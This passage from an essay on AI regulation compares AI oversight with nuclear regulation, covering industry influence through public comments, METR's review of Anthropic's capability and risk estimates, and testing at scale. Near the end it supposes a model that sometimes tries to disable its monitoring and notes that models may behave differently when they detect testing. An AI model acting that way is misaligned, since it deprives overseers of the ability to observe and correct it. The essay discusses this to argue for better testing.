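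Tran and colleagues looked for a different kind of influence, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI and counted the sources that each comment cited. Comments from universities, government bodies and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations also cited more sources than individual companies did, especially laws and government documents, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to these associations.

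The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Its evidence is limited because a citation may be worthless and a company can offer useful data without citing anything. The study also didn't measure whether the comments changed any rules. Earlier research on other federal rules found that businesses had more influence on the final text than other commenters did.

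The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. The danger of companies overwhelming officials with information came up in only one of Wei and colleagues' interviews. Interviewees more often complained that companies withheld information, for example by saying little about their training data. Anthropic's redactions are a recent case, though the company had a better reason than most. Davis-Besse is similar, because the most important evidence was a video that NRC staff hadn't watched. An AI regulator that published every comment it received would still know little about what developers had chosen not to send.

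### No settled measure of safety and no long record

At Davis-Besse, NRC staff had a numerical risk estimate to debate, and Congress's auditors could later show that the agency had accepted more risk than its own limit allowed. AI regulators have no comparable estimate. Experts can test whether a model answers questions about viruses, but they have no accepted way to convert the score into a yearly chance of disaster.

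METR's work at Anthropic shows that even the simpler question of how fast a company's models are improving has different answers depending on the method. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. A utility and the NRC may also disagree about how fast a crack is growing, but both can measure its size.

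METR and Anthropic also disagreed about where the company stood against its own safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR has also reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

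Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts from a definition of the public interest, so it is harder to meet without an agreed measure. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed gave 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Critics who think an AI regulator is too strict would have the same difficulty as those who think it is captured. A regulator could help both groups by publishing provisional limits, even crude ones, so that outsiders could see when it departed from them.

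Nuclear power also has a long record. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and inspectors have recorded thousands of small failures that help engineers predict larger ones. The NRC needed that experience to stop enforcing every requirement equally and concentrate on the ones that mattered most. An AI regulator that tried to inspect only the important risks from its first day would largely be guessing which ones they were. It should expect to check more than it needs to at first and drop some checks later.

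AI has one big advantage here, because testing a model is cheap and harmless compared with melting a reactor. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring in 1 out of every 1,000 attempts at a task. Testers who run the task 100 times will probably see nothing wrong, but they are very likely to catch it if they run the task 3,000 times:

$$0.999^{100} \approx 90\% \qquad\qquad 0.999^{3000} \approx 5\%$$

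With enough access and computing power, an AI regulator could test a model and learn in a few days how often it misbehaves in a given situation, whereas the NRC has had to wait years for some rare faults to appear. But the tests would cover only situations that somebody had thought of, and a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

The next model would also need its own tests. But if developers had to preserve old models and their test records, the regulator could re-examine them after an incident for warnings that the original testers missed.
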